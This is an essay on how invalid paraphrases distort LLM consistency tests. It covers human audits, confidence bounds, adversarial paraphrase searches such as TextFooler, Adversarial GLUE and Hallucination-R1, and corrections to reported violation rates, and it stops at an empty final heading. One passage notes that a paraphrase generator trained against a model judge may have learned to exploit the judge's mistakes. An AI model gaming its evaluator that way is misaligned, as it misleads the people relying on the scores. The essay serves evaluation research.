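In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) checked 1,000 paraphrases of 200 opinion questions. One of them read every paraphrase, and about 7% needed small corrections. With only one reader, they could not measure agreement between readers. Some doubtful pairs remained. One original question asks whether higher education should be free for students, while its accepted paraphrase asks about support for "publicly funded college education for all citizens". A publicly funded college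 can still charge fees, so a model can answer no to the first question and yes to the second without contradicting itself.

The third plan limits the raters' work to the pairs that affect the reported result, but it doesn't show how common invalid pairs are in the whole test. Suppose a test has 2,000 pairs, of which 80 are invalid, and a model's answers differ on 200 pairs, including 50 of the invalid ones. Raters who read those 200 can remove 50 false violations, but they never see the 30 invalid pairs on which the answers agreed. A quarter of the pairs they read are invalid, compared with 4% of the whole test.

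If raters read only the pairs that the test has reported as violations, they can't find the violations it missed. Suppose a rewriter changes "at least 100 deaths" to "at least 1,000 deaths" and the model forecasts 30% both times. The model has probably failed to account for the number, but the pair passes because the answers agree, and nobody reads it. The raters' corrections can therefore only lower the number of violations, which biases the result in the model's favor.

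Raters who know that the model failed on a pair may judge the two prompts' equivalence in a way that excuses or blames the model. A tester who needs to check violations, for instance to sort them by cause, should mix them with a similar number of pairs that passed and hide the model's answers from the raters. If the raters reject far more of the violating pairs than of the passing pairs, invalid paraphrases are probably causing some of the violations.

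A random sample is the best basis for estimating the share of invalid pairs. The tester can sample each type of paraphrase separately, as Kim and colleagues did, so that rare types are included. Taking only one paraphrase per original question also helps, because an ambiguous original can invalidate all of its paraphrases. The 500 pairs that people checked for *Hallucination-R1* came from only 100 questions, with five paraphrases each, so they give a less precise estimate than 500 pairs from different questions would.

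### How many pairs to check

Suppose the raters find no invalid pair in a random sample of 100. If the true share of invalid pairs is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

A clean sample of 100 is thus compatible with an invalid share of almost 3%, or about 300 invalid paraphrases in a set of 10,000. Medical researchers use the shortcut 3/n, known as the *rule of three*, to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for 100 clean pairs rises to 4.5%.

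| Clean pairs checked | Upper 95% bound on the invalid share |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the raters find invalid pairs, the tester needs a two-sided interval. When 2 of 50 pairs are invalid, the observed share is 4%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to about 14%. A sample of 50 would contain two or more invalid pairs only 2.5% of the time if the true share were at the lower end, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. Bentham and Srikumar's audit of their best generator had this result, so the true share of equivalent paraphrases, which they reported as 96%, could be anywhere from about 86% to 99.5%.

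For Kim and colleagues' 9 failures in 328 pairs, the same method gives an invalid share of 1.3% to 5.1%. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If all nine failures were among the roughly 113 pairs with a replaced object name, the invalid share for that group would be between about 4% and 15%. The other 215 pairs would then have no failures, and the upper bound on their invalid share would be about 1.4%.

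These intervals account for sampling error but not for mistaken verdicts. If control pairs show that the raters notice only half of the invalid pairs, the 3% bound for a sample of 100 in which they found none rises to roughly 6%.

A tester who can collect 300 judgments can have 300 pairs read once or 100 pairs read three times. The first option gives a narrower confidence interval, but the second reveals the raters' mistakes. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined a similar choice in simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings, and found that the best division depended on the measure used. For an audit, a reasonable compromise is to have one rater read the whole sample and two more read part of it.

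### Three figures that papers report

| Figure | What it measures | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid pairs | How many paraphrases meet the standard | A final verdict on each pair in a random sample |
| Agreement among raters | Whether people apply the standard in the same way | At least two people's verdicts on the same pairs |
| Agreement between raters and a pipeline | Whether the program decides as a person would | Human verdicts on pairs that the program accepted and pairs that it rejected |

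High agreement among raters, or between raters and a program, doesn't guarantee that the paraphrases are valid. Raters can agree perfectly that half of them are invalid, and raters and a program can agree because they overlook the same changes. Raters can also agree with each other more than with a program. In the paraphrase ratings that Romanou and colleagues collected, weighted kappa was 0.78 among the people but 0.68 between the people and the LLM judge.

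In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define the *accessibility* of a question as the probability that a model answers it correctly when it is asked in a randomly chosen valid wording. To validate their wordings, they divided 1,072 pairs among five annotators, who answered the same question as in Faghih and colleagues' *Same Question, Different Answers*. The annotators agreed with the automatic pipeline on 96.9% of 460 pairs from SimpleQA, 97.7% of 380 from GSM8K and 98.0% of 232 from TruthfulQA. These percentages match the earlier ones, so the two papers probably share annotations. The paper states that the percentages measure agreement between the annotators and the pipeline, not among the annotators.

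The authors say the pipeline had retained the annotated pairs. If so, the percentages also estimate the share of valid pairs, and the annotators rejected about 28 of the 1,072. The percentages can't show whether a second annotator would have given the same verdicts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that dividing items among separate groups of raters adds variation, since each group has its own habits. Having all five annotators judge some of the same pairs would have revealed those habits.

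The accessibility results cover six sets of questions, but the validation table covers only three. The missing ones include MMLU and a set of tool-use tasks, whose paraphrases may contain different kinds of error.

### Paraphrases written by people

A tester can also have people write the paraphrases. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) did this for 1,000 reasoning problems in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* In one type of problem, the model must decide whether an added sentence makes an outcome more or less likely, such as a woman getting a strike when she throws a bowling ball. Three paid workers each wrote three versions of the added sentence, and the screen showed them how many words they had reused.

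One author then read every paraphrase and kept 7,782. If all the workers delivered three versions, there were 9,000 at the start and about 14% failed, so paraphrases written by people are not always valid either. Another author and two outsiders also judged a sample of 100, and agreement among the four validators was 0.81 (Fleiss' kappa).

The standard was looser than bidirectional entailment. A paraphrase could add a detail if the situation and the correct answer stayed the same, so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" counted as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". This is close to the standard of having the same correct answer, which is too loose for forecasts.

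Srikanth and colleagues measured consistency as the probability that a model is right on both of two wordings or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model answers correctly, the measure is the average over all problems of

θ² + (1 − θ)².

A problem answered correctly four times in five scores 0.68. The strongest model, RoBERTa, scored about 0.9 overall. RoBERTa is now of historical interest, but the 2026 studies show that newer models also change their answers when the wording changes.

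RoBERTa was less consistent on human paraphrases than on automatic ones in three of the four sets of problems. The human versions differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure, so they were probably a harder test of consistency across wordings. They were also less similar to the originals in meaning, which may explain part of the lower consistency.

The workers earned about $12 an hour. If a paraphrase takes one minute to write, 9,000 of them take 150 hours and cost about $1,800. Checking them at 20 seconds each takes another 50 hours. A language model can write the same number for far less money, but checking them takes just as long. Paying people to write paraphrases is most worthwhile for a small, varied set that a tester will reuse.

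### Where people miss differences

Even on ordinary subjects, people find paraphrases hard to judge. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), raters scored the output of several language tasks and agreed less on paraphrases (an agreement index of 0.70 to 0.77) than on translations (around 0.88 or higher). The study attributes the lower agreement partly to the unclear boundary between preserving the meaning and changing the structure.

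Equivalence is even harder to check in specialist subjects. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), one expert and two trained raters graded how relevant engineering documents were to a search. All three gave the same grade on only 63.8% of 290 items. These items were not paraphrases, but the result shows that training may not make raters agree on technical material.

When only an expert would notice a difference in meaning, adding lay raters doesn't help, and one expert is more useful than a large panel. One example is the pair "Will the disease's mortality rate exceed 1%?" and "Will the disease's fatality rate exceed 1%?" An epidemiologist would usually take the first to refer to deaths in the whole population and the second to deaths among people who have the disease. If 10% of the population catches it and 5% of those people die, the mortality rate is 0.5% and the fatality rate is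 5%, so the questions have different answers. Ten lay raters could still accept the pair unanimously.

Raters may compare the opening sentences of a long input and skim the rest, where a forecasting question's deadline and exceptions may appear. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal this problem. Kim and colleagues' raters were unanimous more often on the science tasks, which run to several sentences, than on the short household commands. This may be either because the science paraphrases were better or because the raters missed more changes. A tester can reduce the risk by highlighting the changed words and asking raters about each condition separately.

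Fatigue is a particular danger when one person reads everything. In the study by Srikanth and colleagues, one author validated the human paraphrases, and the same author or a co-author validated the automatic ones. More than 15,000 passed in total. After hundreds of valid pairs, a reader expects the next one to be valid too. Short sessions and a random order help. Control pairs placed throughout the work also help, because a rater who starts missing them needs a break.

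## Searching for paraphrases that make a model fail

Most paraphrase tests use whatever rewordings the generator produces. This works poorly for a strong model because its faults are rare. If a model fails on one valid paraphrase in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random paraphrases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A search needs fewer attempts because it uses the tested model's behaviour to decide which paraphrases to try or keep.

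Fluri and colleagues showed that searching for failures in a chess engine, Leela, finds them more often than random sampling does. They rotated and mirrored positions without pawns or castling rights, since this cannot change the value of such positions. Leela's ratings of the original and transformed versions differed by more than 0.75 for 0.01% of random positions. They then had a program repeatedly alter the positions and keep those with the largest differences, and in three runs the share rose to between 0.08% and 0.2%. The extra failures were all real, but a search for paraphrases can also find rewordings that change the question.

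### The legal experiment of 2023

Fluri and colleagues also tested a legal classifier, a version of the early language model BERT. It read a list of facts from a case at the European Court of Human Rights and estimated the probability of a human rights violation. Its accuracy was about 82%.

The researchers took 500 cases and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact at a time, leaving the others unchanged. In the first experiment, they picked ten facts at random from each case and tested three paraphrases of each. The classifier seldom changed its decision, and only when its original estimate was close to 50%. In the second experiment, they reworded only the fact that the classifier weighted most heavily. This changed 50% of its findings of no violation to a violation, while only 7% changed the other way.

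The researchers checked by hand that the reworded facts kept their meaning. This check mattered more in the second experiment, because a slight change to the decisive fact is more likely to affect a verdict than a slight change to a minor one. In a sample of GPT-3.5-turbo's raw output, "shares of several plots of land" in a village became "portions of a few different plots of land" in a town. A share can mean joint ownership of a whole plot, while a portion sounds like a separate piece, and that difference could decide a property dispute.

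The imbalance between the two directions is some evidence that the classifier was at fault, because accidental changes of meaning should weaken the case for a violation about as often as they strengthen it. Fluri and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a strong bias towards finding violations. They also chose which fact to reword before seeing the effect and counted the paraphrases that had no effect.

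### How a search collects invalid paraphrases

A search that keeps only paraphrases that make a model fail is riskier because it favors paraphrases that change the meaning. Changing the question can easily change the model's answer, so an invalid paraphrase is more likely than a valid one to be counted as a failure.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 950 are valid and 50 invalid. The tested model changes its answer on 2% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones. A search that keeps every paraphrase that changes the answer collects 19 real faults and 30 false violations. The share of invalid paraphrases rises from 5% of the candidates to 61% of those collected.

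An automatic equivalence check helps at first. If it removes 40 of the 50 invalid candidates and no valid ones, the search yields 19 real faults and 6 false violations. But a search that builds on its successes will produce more of the invalid candidates that the check misses, because they get through and often change the answer. If the check misses dropped conditions, and 200 of the next 1,000 candidates drop one, the search yields 16 real faults and 120 false violations.

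| Search | Valid candidates | Invalid candidates | Real faults | False violations | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 950 | 50 | 19 | 30 | 61% |
| With a check | 950 | 10 | 19 | 6 | 24% |
| With a check, after the search has adapted to it | 800 | 200 | 16 | 120 | 88% |

A tester who measured the check's error rate on ordinary paraphrases would not expect the result in the last row. If a stronger model changes its answer on only 0.2% of valid paraphrases, the search without a check finds about 2 real faults and the same 30 false violations.

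### What stricter checks did to success rates

Researchers call these searches *adversarial attacks*, and an altered input that makes a model fail is an *adversarial example*. Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). Both attacks replaced words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changed, for example from "positive" to "negative" for a film review. In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier classified the new version as negative, which is a reasonable reading.

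Human judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues considered the minimum for a valid example.

They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its checks. They used human judgments to set higher thresholds for the similarity of swapped words and of whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table compares the two versions in attacks on BERT. The judges rated only the reviews.

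| Data set | Meaning rating, original checks | Meaning rating, strict checks | Success, original checks | Success, strict checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

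Strict thresholds also remove valid rewordings, so the drop does not measure how many of the original successes were invalid. Some of the remaining successes may also be invalid, since an average rating of about 4 can include some low ratings. The similarity thresholds reduced success much more than the grammar checker did. On MR, removing the grammar checker raised success from 10.6% to only 11.6%, while removing the threshold for swapped words raised it to 52.9%.

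A looser check can make one search look better than another. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but this advantage came from TextFooler's more lenient checks. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same checks, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's original checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

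An automatic score can even reward leniency, as a 2024 competition shows. The entrants altered texts so that misinformation classifiers would change their decisions. The score for each text was

score = C × M × S.

C is 1 if the classifier changed its decision and 0 if it didn't. M is an automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the new text preserves the meaning. S measures how similar the two texts are letter by letter, so deleting a "not" barely lowers it.

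In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) loosened an existing attack so that it could choose from more substitute words, including less suitable ones. Against a BERT model that detects propaganda, the attack's success rate rose from 69% to 80%, while M fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, so the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.49. Across all the tasks and classifiers in this comparison, M averaged between 0.43 and 0.73.

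M is a model's estimate of similarity, so an M of 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of the texts were valid. Multiplying the three numbers also means that a higher success rate can offset lost meaning in an attack's score. A consistency test shouldn't count paraphrases that change the question, however often they change the answer.

### Counting only the examples that people accept

A *human-corrected success rate* counts a success only if people accept the altered input as valid:

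corrected rate = (altered inputs that the model gets wrong and people accept) / (original inputs that the model gets right).

The uncorrected rate does not require that people accept the input. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported both kinds of rate when they built a difficult test set from attacks on five language tasks. Five annotators labelled each altered input that passed automatic filters. The researchers kept an input if at least four annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

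After correction, TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 9.0%, and every attack's rate was below 11% on every task. Wang and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

That conclusion overstates how many examples people rejected, because automatic filters removed most of them first. One filter removed examples that didn't also fool other models, but failing to fool them doesn't show that an example's meaning had changed. Another removed texts with more than 15% of their words changed. For attacks that replaced or misspelled words, the two filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples, depending on the task. The annotation step then removed 53% to 71% of the rest, a range calculated from the published breakdown.

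For TextFooler on film reviews, about 37% of the examples that reached the annotators passed. If the same share of all its successes had been valid, the corrected success rate would be about 35% instead of 9%, still far below the uncorrected 95%. The true rate is probably lower than 35%, because the annotators never saw the most heavily altered texts.

The annotators also applied a looser standard than a paraphrase test needs. They labelled the altered text for the task, so an example could pass with a changed meaning if the correct label stayed the same. In one example, the task was to decide whether two questions are equivalent. The attack changed "influenced" to "infected" in the first question, producing "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?" The second question asks who has had the greatest influence. The official answer is still that the questions are equivalent,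 presumably because the annotators read "infected" as a slip. A model that takes the word literally and answers that the questions differ is marked wrong.

A tester who can't have people check every success can use a random sample. Suppose a search changes the answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and people accept 35 of 50 randomly chosen successes. The corrected rate is

20% × 0.70 = 14%.

The 95% interval from sampling error is about 11% to 16%. The sample has to come from the search's successes, because valid paraphrases are rarer there than among all candidates. The corrected rate may also be slightly too low if the search stops at its first success on each question, because a longer search might have found a valid paraphrase where people rejected the first one.

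### A generator trained to find failures

In 2026, *Hallucination-R1* applied the idea to paraphrases of whole questions. Its generator, the small model Qwen2.5-3B, learned by trial and error to reword factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the generator got no reward for one that didn't. In the first stage of training, it earned rewards for valid and varied paraphrases. In the second, a paraphrase also had to make another model give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly in the original wording.

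The test counted a failure only if the model had answered the original question correctly, DeepSeek-V3 accepted the paraphrase, and the model then answered the paraphrase wrongly. The table gives the TruthfulQA results as shares of the questions that each model answered correctly in their original wording.

| Tested model | Fails on a single paraphrase | Fails on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
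| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 failed more often on the other two sets of questions, with 9.9% and 8.3% for a single paraphrase.

Graduate students then judged paraphrases of 100 TruthfulQA questions without seeing any answers. By majority vote, they accepted 83% of single paraphrases. DeepSeek-V3 had accepted 87.5% on the full set, and two other language models 83.7% and 85.8%. The rates are similar, but the students and the models may have rejected different paraphrases. The students' sample also came from all the paraphrases, not just those that had caused failures, so it can't be used to correct the failure rates directly.

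Even if 17% of the paraphrases were invalid, the judge accepted all of them, and the tested model answered every one wrongly, they would account for only 17 of Qwen2.5-3B's 48 percentage points. Most of its failures must therefore have another cause, probably sensitivity to wording. For GPT-5, the same 17% would be more than enough to explain all 6.2 points. The real share is probably smaller, because the judge rejected many paraphrases and GPT-5 may have answered some invalid ones correctly. But the published figures don't rule out that most of GPT-5's failures were false violations.

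Using five paraphrases gives invalid ones more chances to cause a failure. Suppose 3% of the paraphrases are invalid, pass the judge and lead to a wrong answer. If these errors are independent, the share of questions with at least one of them is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%,

which is close to GPT-5's 14.6%.

DeepSeek-V3 accepted 65% of the paraphrases before training, 80% after the first stage and 87% after the second. But it also supervised the training, so the generator may have learned to exploit its mistakes instead of getting better at preserving meaning. The other judges and the students accepted almost as many paraphrases, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale, but even a few percent of wrongly accepted paraphrases would matter for GPT-5.

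*Hallucination-R1* reports further analyses meant to show that the failures don't come from changes of meaning. In one, paraphrases that caused failures were similar in length and sentence structure to those that didn't, but changing a date or a name can change a question's meaning without affecting either. Another compared embeddings of each question combined with the model's answer, and the distances were larger when the model failed. This would happen even if the paraphrases preserved the meaning exactly, because in every failure the new answer differs from the original.

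A search may be unnecessary for weaker models. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, single paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially trained for the task, caused failures in 50.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for the trained generator's paraphrases. However, DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own paraphrases in this comparison.

Training a model on failures caused by invalid paraphrases can do further harm, because the model learns to give the original answer to a different question. It may then look more consistent because it ignores the change. After training on the generator's paraphrases, Qwen3-8B answered 16.9% of the SimpleQuestions items correctly in every accepted wording, up from 6.1%. Some of this gain could have come from learning to ignore real differences. In 2020, Morris and colleagues found that poor examples did slight harm. Adding TextFooler's 7,382 examples to the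 training data slightly lowered a classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding 825 examples from the stricter version slightly raised it.

GPT-5 failed on single paraphrases of about 40 of the 645 TruthfulQA questions that it had first answered correctly. A few people could read all 40 pairs in an afternoon and judge whether each paraphrase kept the question's meaning. If they decided that 30 did, the corrected failure rate would be 30/645, or 4.7%.

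## How invalid paraphrases distort the measured rate

People can read 40 failures in an afternoon, but a large test may report thousands of violations. The tester can still estimate how many of them are false from three quantities:

- q, the share of pairs that are invalid
- t, the violation rate on valid pairs
- d, the violation rate on invalid pairs

Valid pairs make up 1 − q of the test and produce violations at the rate t. Invalid pairs make up the remaining q and produce violations at the rate d. The reported rate is therefore

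r = (1 − q)t + qd.

The tester wants to know t but observes r. Suppose 5% of the pairs are invalid, and each model changes its answer on 60% of those. The table shows the results for three models with different values of t on a test of 10,000 pairs.

| True rate t | Real faults | False violations | Reported rate r | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 300 | 22.0% | 86% |
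| 4% | 380 | 300 | 6.8% | 56% |
| 1% | 95 | 300 | 3.95% | 24% |

As models improve, real faults become rarer but the number of false violations stays the same, so a reported violation is less likely to be real. The test also understates the improvement. Between the first model and the third, the true rate falls by a factor of 20, but the reported rate falls by a factor of less than 6. A model that never contradicted itself would still have a reported rate of 3%.

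For 90% of the third model's reported violations to be real, the share of invalid pairs would have to be below about 0.19%. To show this by the rule of three, a tester would have to audit about 1,600 pairs and find no invalid ones.

The formula treats every violation on an invalid pair as false, which slightly undercounts the model's errors. Suppose a model forecasts 30% for "at least 100 deaths" and 70% for "more than 100 deaths". The pair is invalid, but the model has still made a mistake, because the second event cannot be more likely than the first. The paraphrase check doesn't establish this mistake, though, since it assumes that the two questions mean the same thing.

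### Models that notice a change of meaning

The rate d depends on the model as well as on the paraphrases. A model that is sensitive to changes in a question's meaning changes its answer more often when a paraphrase alters that meaning, so it has a higher d than a less sensitive model. A paraphrase test counts these changed answers as inconsistencies, which lowers the more sensitive model's score.

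Suppose a careless model has a true violation rate of 3% and changes its answer on 30% of invalid pairs. A careful model has a true rate of 1% and changes its answer on 90% of them. With 5% invalid pairs, the reported rates are

careless: 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.35%
careful: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90% = 5.45%.

The careful model is three times as consistent but scores worse, because it gains 1.9 points on valid pairs and loses 3 on invalid ones. Models with similar values of t are the most likely to switch ranks, because a small difference in d can then outweigh the difference in t.

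### Several paraphrases per question

Many tests ask each question in several wordings and report a violation if any two answers differ too much. If a share q of the paraphrases is invalid and the errors are independent, the probability that a set of k paraphrases contains at least one invalid paraphrase is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The last column of the table gives the probability that at least one invalid paraphrase causes a violation, again with d at 60%.

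| Paraphrases per question | Sets with an invalid paraphrase | Sets with a violation caused by one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |

In practice the errors are not independent, because an ambiguous original can make all of its paraphrases invalid. The invalid paraphrases are then concentrated in fewer sets. If 5% of paraphrases are invalid and each set has ten, the share of sets with at least one invalid paraphrase can be as low as 5%, when every paraphrase in those sets is invalid. It can be at most 50%, when no set has more than one.

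A tester can make the score less sensitive by reporting a violation only if at least two of the ten paraphrases get a different answer from the original. If the errors are independent, this lowers the rate of false violations from 26% to about 3%. It also misses any real fault that appears under only one wording, and it doesn't help much when the rewriter makes the same mistake several times.

### The 13 violations of 2023

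The forecasting test by Fluri and colleagues used three paraphrases per question and a worst-case score. GPT-4 had a strong violation on 13 of the 104 questions. Fluri and colleagues removed invalid paraphrases by hand but did not estimate how many they had missed, so any correction is hypothetical. The table shows the expected number of questions with a strong violation caused by an invalid paraphrase.

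| Invalid paraphrases left after the hand check | Share of these that cause a gap above 0.2 | Expected questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 60% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 30% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 60% | 9.1 |

In the last row, invalid paraphrases could account for 9 of GPT-4's 13 strong violations. That estimate is probably too high, because a small change of meaning, like most of those in the banana question, rarely justifies a gap of 0.2. Some of the affected questions might also have had a real violation. But even if only 2% of the paraphrases were bad, more than a quarter of GPT-4's strong violations would still be in doubt. GPT-3.5-turbo had 32 strong violations, so nine false ones would affect its result much less.

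### Faults that the test doesn't report

Errors can also make a model look better than it is, for example when the paraphrases hardly differ from the originals. The rate t depends on the model and on how much the valid paraphrases change the wording. If a model changes its answer on 1% of near-copies and 9% of free rewordings, its t is 5% on an even mixture but only 1.8% when nine out of ten paraphrases are near-copies. An audit of validity would not reveal the difference, because every pair can be valid in both cases.

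Invalid pairs can also hide errors, because a model may give the same answer to questions whose correct answers differ. In the test with 10,000 pairs, the answers matched on 200 of the 500 invalid ones. A tester can look for such errors with a separate check that uses pairs of questions written to have different answers. Consistently wrong answers also pass the consistency test, like those of the forecaster that always says 50%.

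Fluri and colleagues expected the inconsistency rate they measured for GPT-4 to be too low, because GPT-4 had written the paraphrases and may handle its own phrasing better than other people's. They argued that a model's failure on a test it wrote is still a real bug, while a pass means less. But a failure is a bug only if the paraphrase is valid. Invalid paraphrases raise the measured rate, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger.

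### Metamorphic prompt testing

An experiment with computer programs shows several of these errors together. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, used paraphrases to find faulty code without knowing the correct output. They tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4, now of historical interest, on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks. The method has five steps:

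1. GPT-4 writes a program from the original description of the task. This is the program under test.
2. GPT-4 paraphrases the description. The function's name, its inputs and any sample results stay as they were.
3. GPT-4 writes another program from each paraphrase.
4. A tool generates up to 20 inputs that exercise as much of the first program as possible, and all the programs run on them.
5. The method reports the first program as faulty if more than half of the others disagree with it on at least one input.

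HumanEval comes with its own tests, which Wang and Zhu used only to check the method's reports. GPT-4 had written 140 correct programs and 24 faulty ones. With five paraphrases, the method found 18 of the faulty programs (75%) and wrongly reported 12 of the correct ones (8.6%) as faulty. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version of the method | Faulty programs found (of 24) | Correct programs reported (of 140) |
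|---|---|---|
| Three paraphrases | 14 | 9 |
| Five paraphrases | 18 | 12 |
| Seven paraphrases | 18 | 16 |
| Five repeats of the original wording | 13 or 14 | 10 |
| Five paraphrases, any disagreement counts | 18 or 20 | 31 |

Two rows give alternative figures because the published percentages conflict. In the last row, for example, the detection rate implies that the stricter rule found 20 faulty programs, but the precision and overall accuracy imply 18. If 18 is right, the stricter rule found no more faults than the majority rule and raised 19 more false alarms.

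Repeating the original wording found most of the faults that paraphrasing found, so chance variation in GPT-4's output was enough to expose them. Paraphrasing found only four or five more. Going from five paraphrases to seven added false alarms but no detections, and Wang and Zhu suggest that some of the extra paraphrases were not true paraphrases.

Manual inspection of the failures showed that most misses came from paraphrases that were too similar. One task asks for the number of n-digit positive integers that begin or end with 1. The two printed paraphrases change "total quantity" to "total amount" or "total number" and little else. GPT-4 wrote nearly the same wrong program each time, so the programs agreed.

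Wang and Zhu attribute most false alarms to GPT-4 making the same mistake on similar paraphrases, but their own example suggests that the paraphrases changed the task. The original task is to "remove all elements that occur more than once" from a list. The paraphrases use "repeating" or "duplicate" integers instead, which most programmers would take to mean that one copy stays. The list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 would then become 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of the 1, 3, 4 required by the original wording. The printed prompts include no sample result to show which reading is intended, so GPT-4 may have answered every version correctly. Majority voting didn't help because the rewriter had changed the meaning in the same way each time.

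Wang and Zhu counted an alarm as false whenever the original program was correct, so the 8.6% is not the rate of false violations as defined for consistency tests. If GPT-4 solved the original task but failed on three valid paraphrases, it was inconsistent, even though the program under test was correct.

### A filter that lowers both rates

An example shows how many real faults a strict equivalence check can cause a test to miss. Suppose the test starts with 10,000 pairs, of which 7,500 are valid and close to the original wording, 2,000 are valid but freely reworded, and 500 are invalid. The check removes 10% of the close rewordings, 60% of the free ones and 80% of the invalid pairs.

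| Type of pair | Violation rate | Pairs before | Violations before | Pairs after | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, close | 2% | 7,500 | 150 | 6,750 | 135 |
| Valid, free | 11.5% | 2,000 | 230 | 800 | 92 |
| Invalid | 60% | 500 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | – | 10,000 | 680 | 7,650 | 287 |

After filtering, the invalid share q falls from 5% to 1.3%, and the share of reported violations that are real rises from 56% to 79%. But the violation rate on valid pairs also falls, from 4.0% to 3.0%, even though the model is the same, because the filter removed 153 real violations along with 240 false ones. A tester who sees the reported rate fall from 6.8% to 3.8% might wrongly conclude that the whole drop came from removing invalid paraphrases.

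The new reported rate is close to 4.0%, the true rate on the original set of valid pairs, only because the remaining false violations nearly offset the real ones that were lost. Errors in opposite directions can make a poor measurement look accurate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a judge of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but the measured rate changed by only 4 points.

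To find out how a filter's rejection of valid pairs affects the measured failure rate, the tester can have people judge a random sample of the rejected pairs and then run the model on the ones they accept. In this example, the model would fail on 7.8% of the valid pairs that the filter rejected, compared with 3.0% of the valid pairs it kept.

### Correcting the reported rate

If an audit provides estimates of q and d, the tester can solve the formula for the true rate:

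t = (r − qd) / (1 − q).

Epidemiologists have long used a correction of this kind. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. It uses a test's *sensitivity*, the share of ill people who test positive, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people who test negative:

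true share = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In a paraphrase test, the equivalent of the disease is an inconsistency that a valid paraphrase would reveal. If a pair has this inconsistency, the test reports it when the paraphrase is valid, which has probability 1 − q, or when the paraphrase is invalid and changes the answer, which has probability qd. The sensitivity is therefore 1 − q + qd. If a pair doesn't have the inconsistency, the test reports one only when an invalid paraphrase changes the answer, so the specificity is 1 − qd. Substituting these values gives the formula for t. This assumes that invalid paraphrases are equally common, and equally likely to change the answer, for pairs with and without the inconsistency.

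For example, suppose a test of 2,000 pairs reports 136 violations, or 6.8%. Raters audit a random 300 of the pairs and reject 15, so q is estimated at 5%. The model's answers differed on 9 of these 15, so d is estimated at 60%. The corrected rate is

t = (0.068 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.95 = 4.0%.

The tester needs a separate d for each model, but can calculate each one from the same verdicts by looking up that model's answers on the 15 invalid pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one audit for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. In a paraphrase test, the invalid share is the same for every model, but d varies. Applying one model's d to all of them would still penalize the models that read carefully.

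### The uncertainty of the correction

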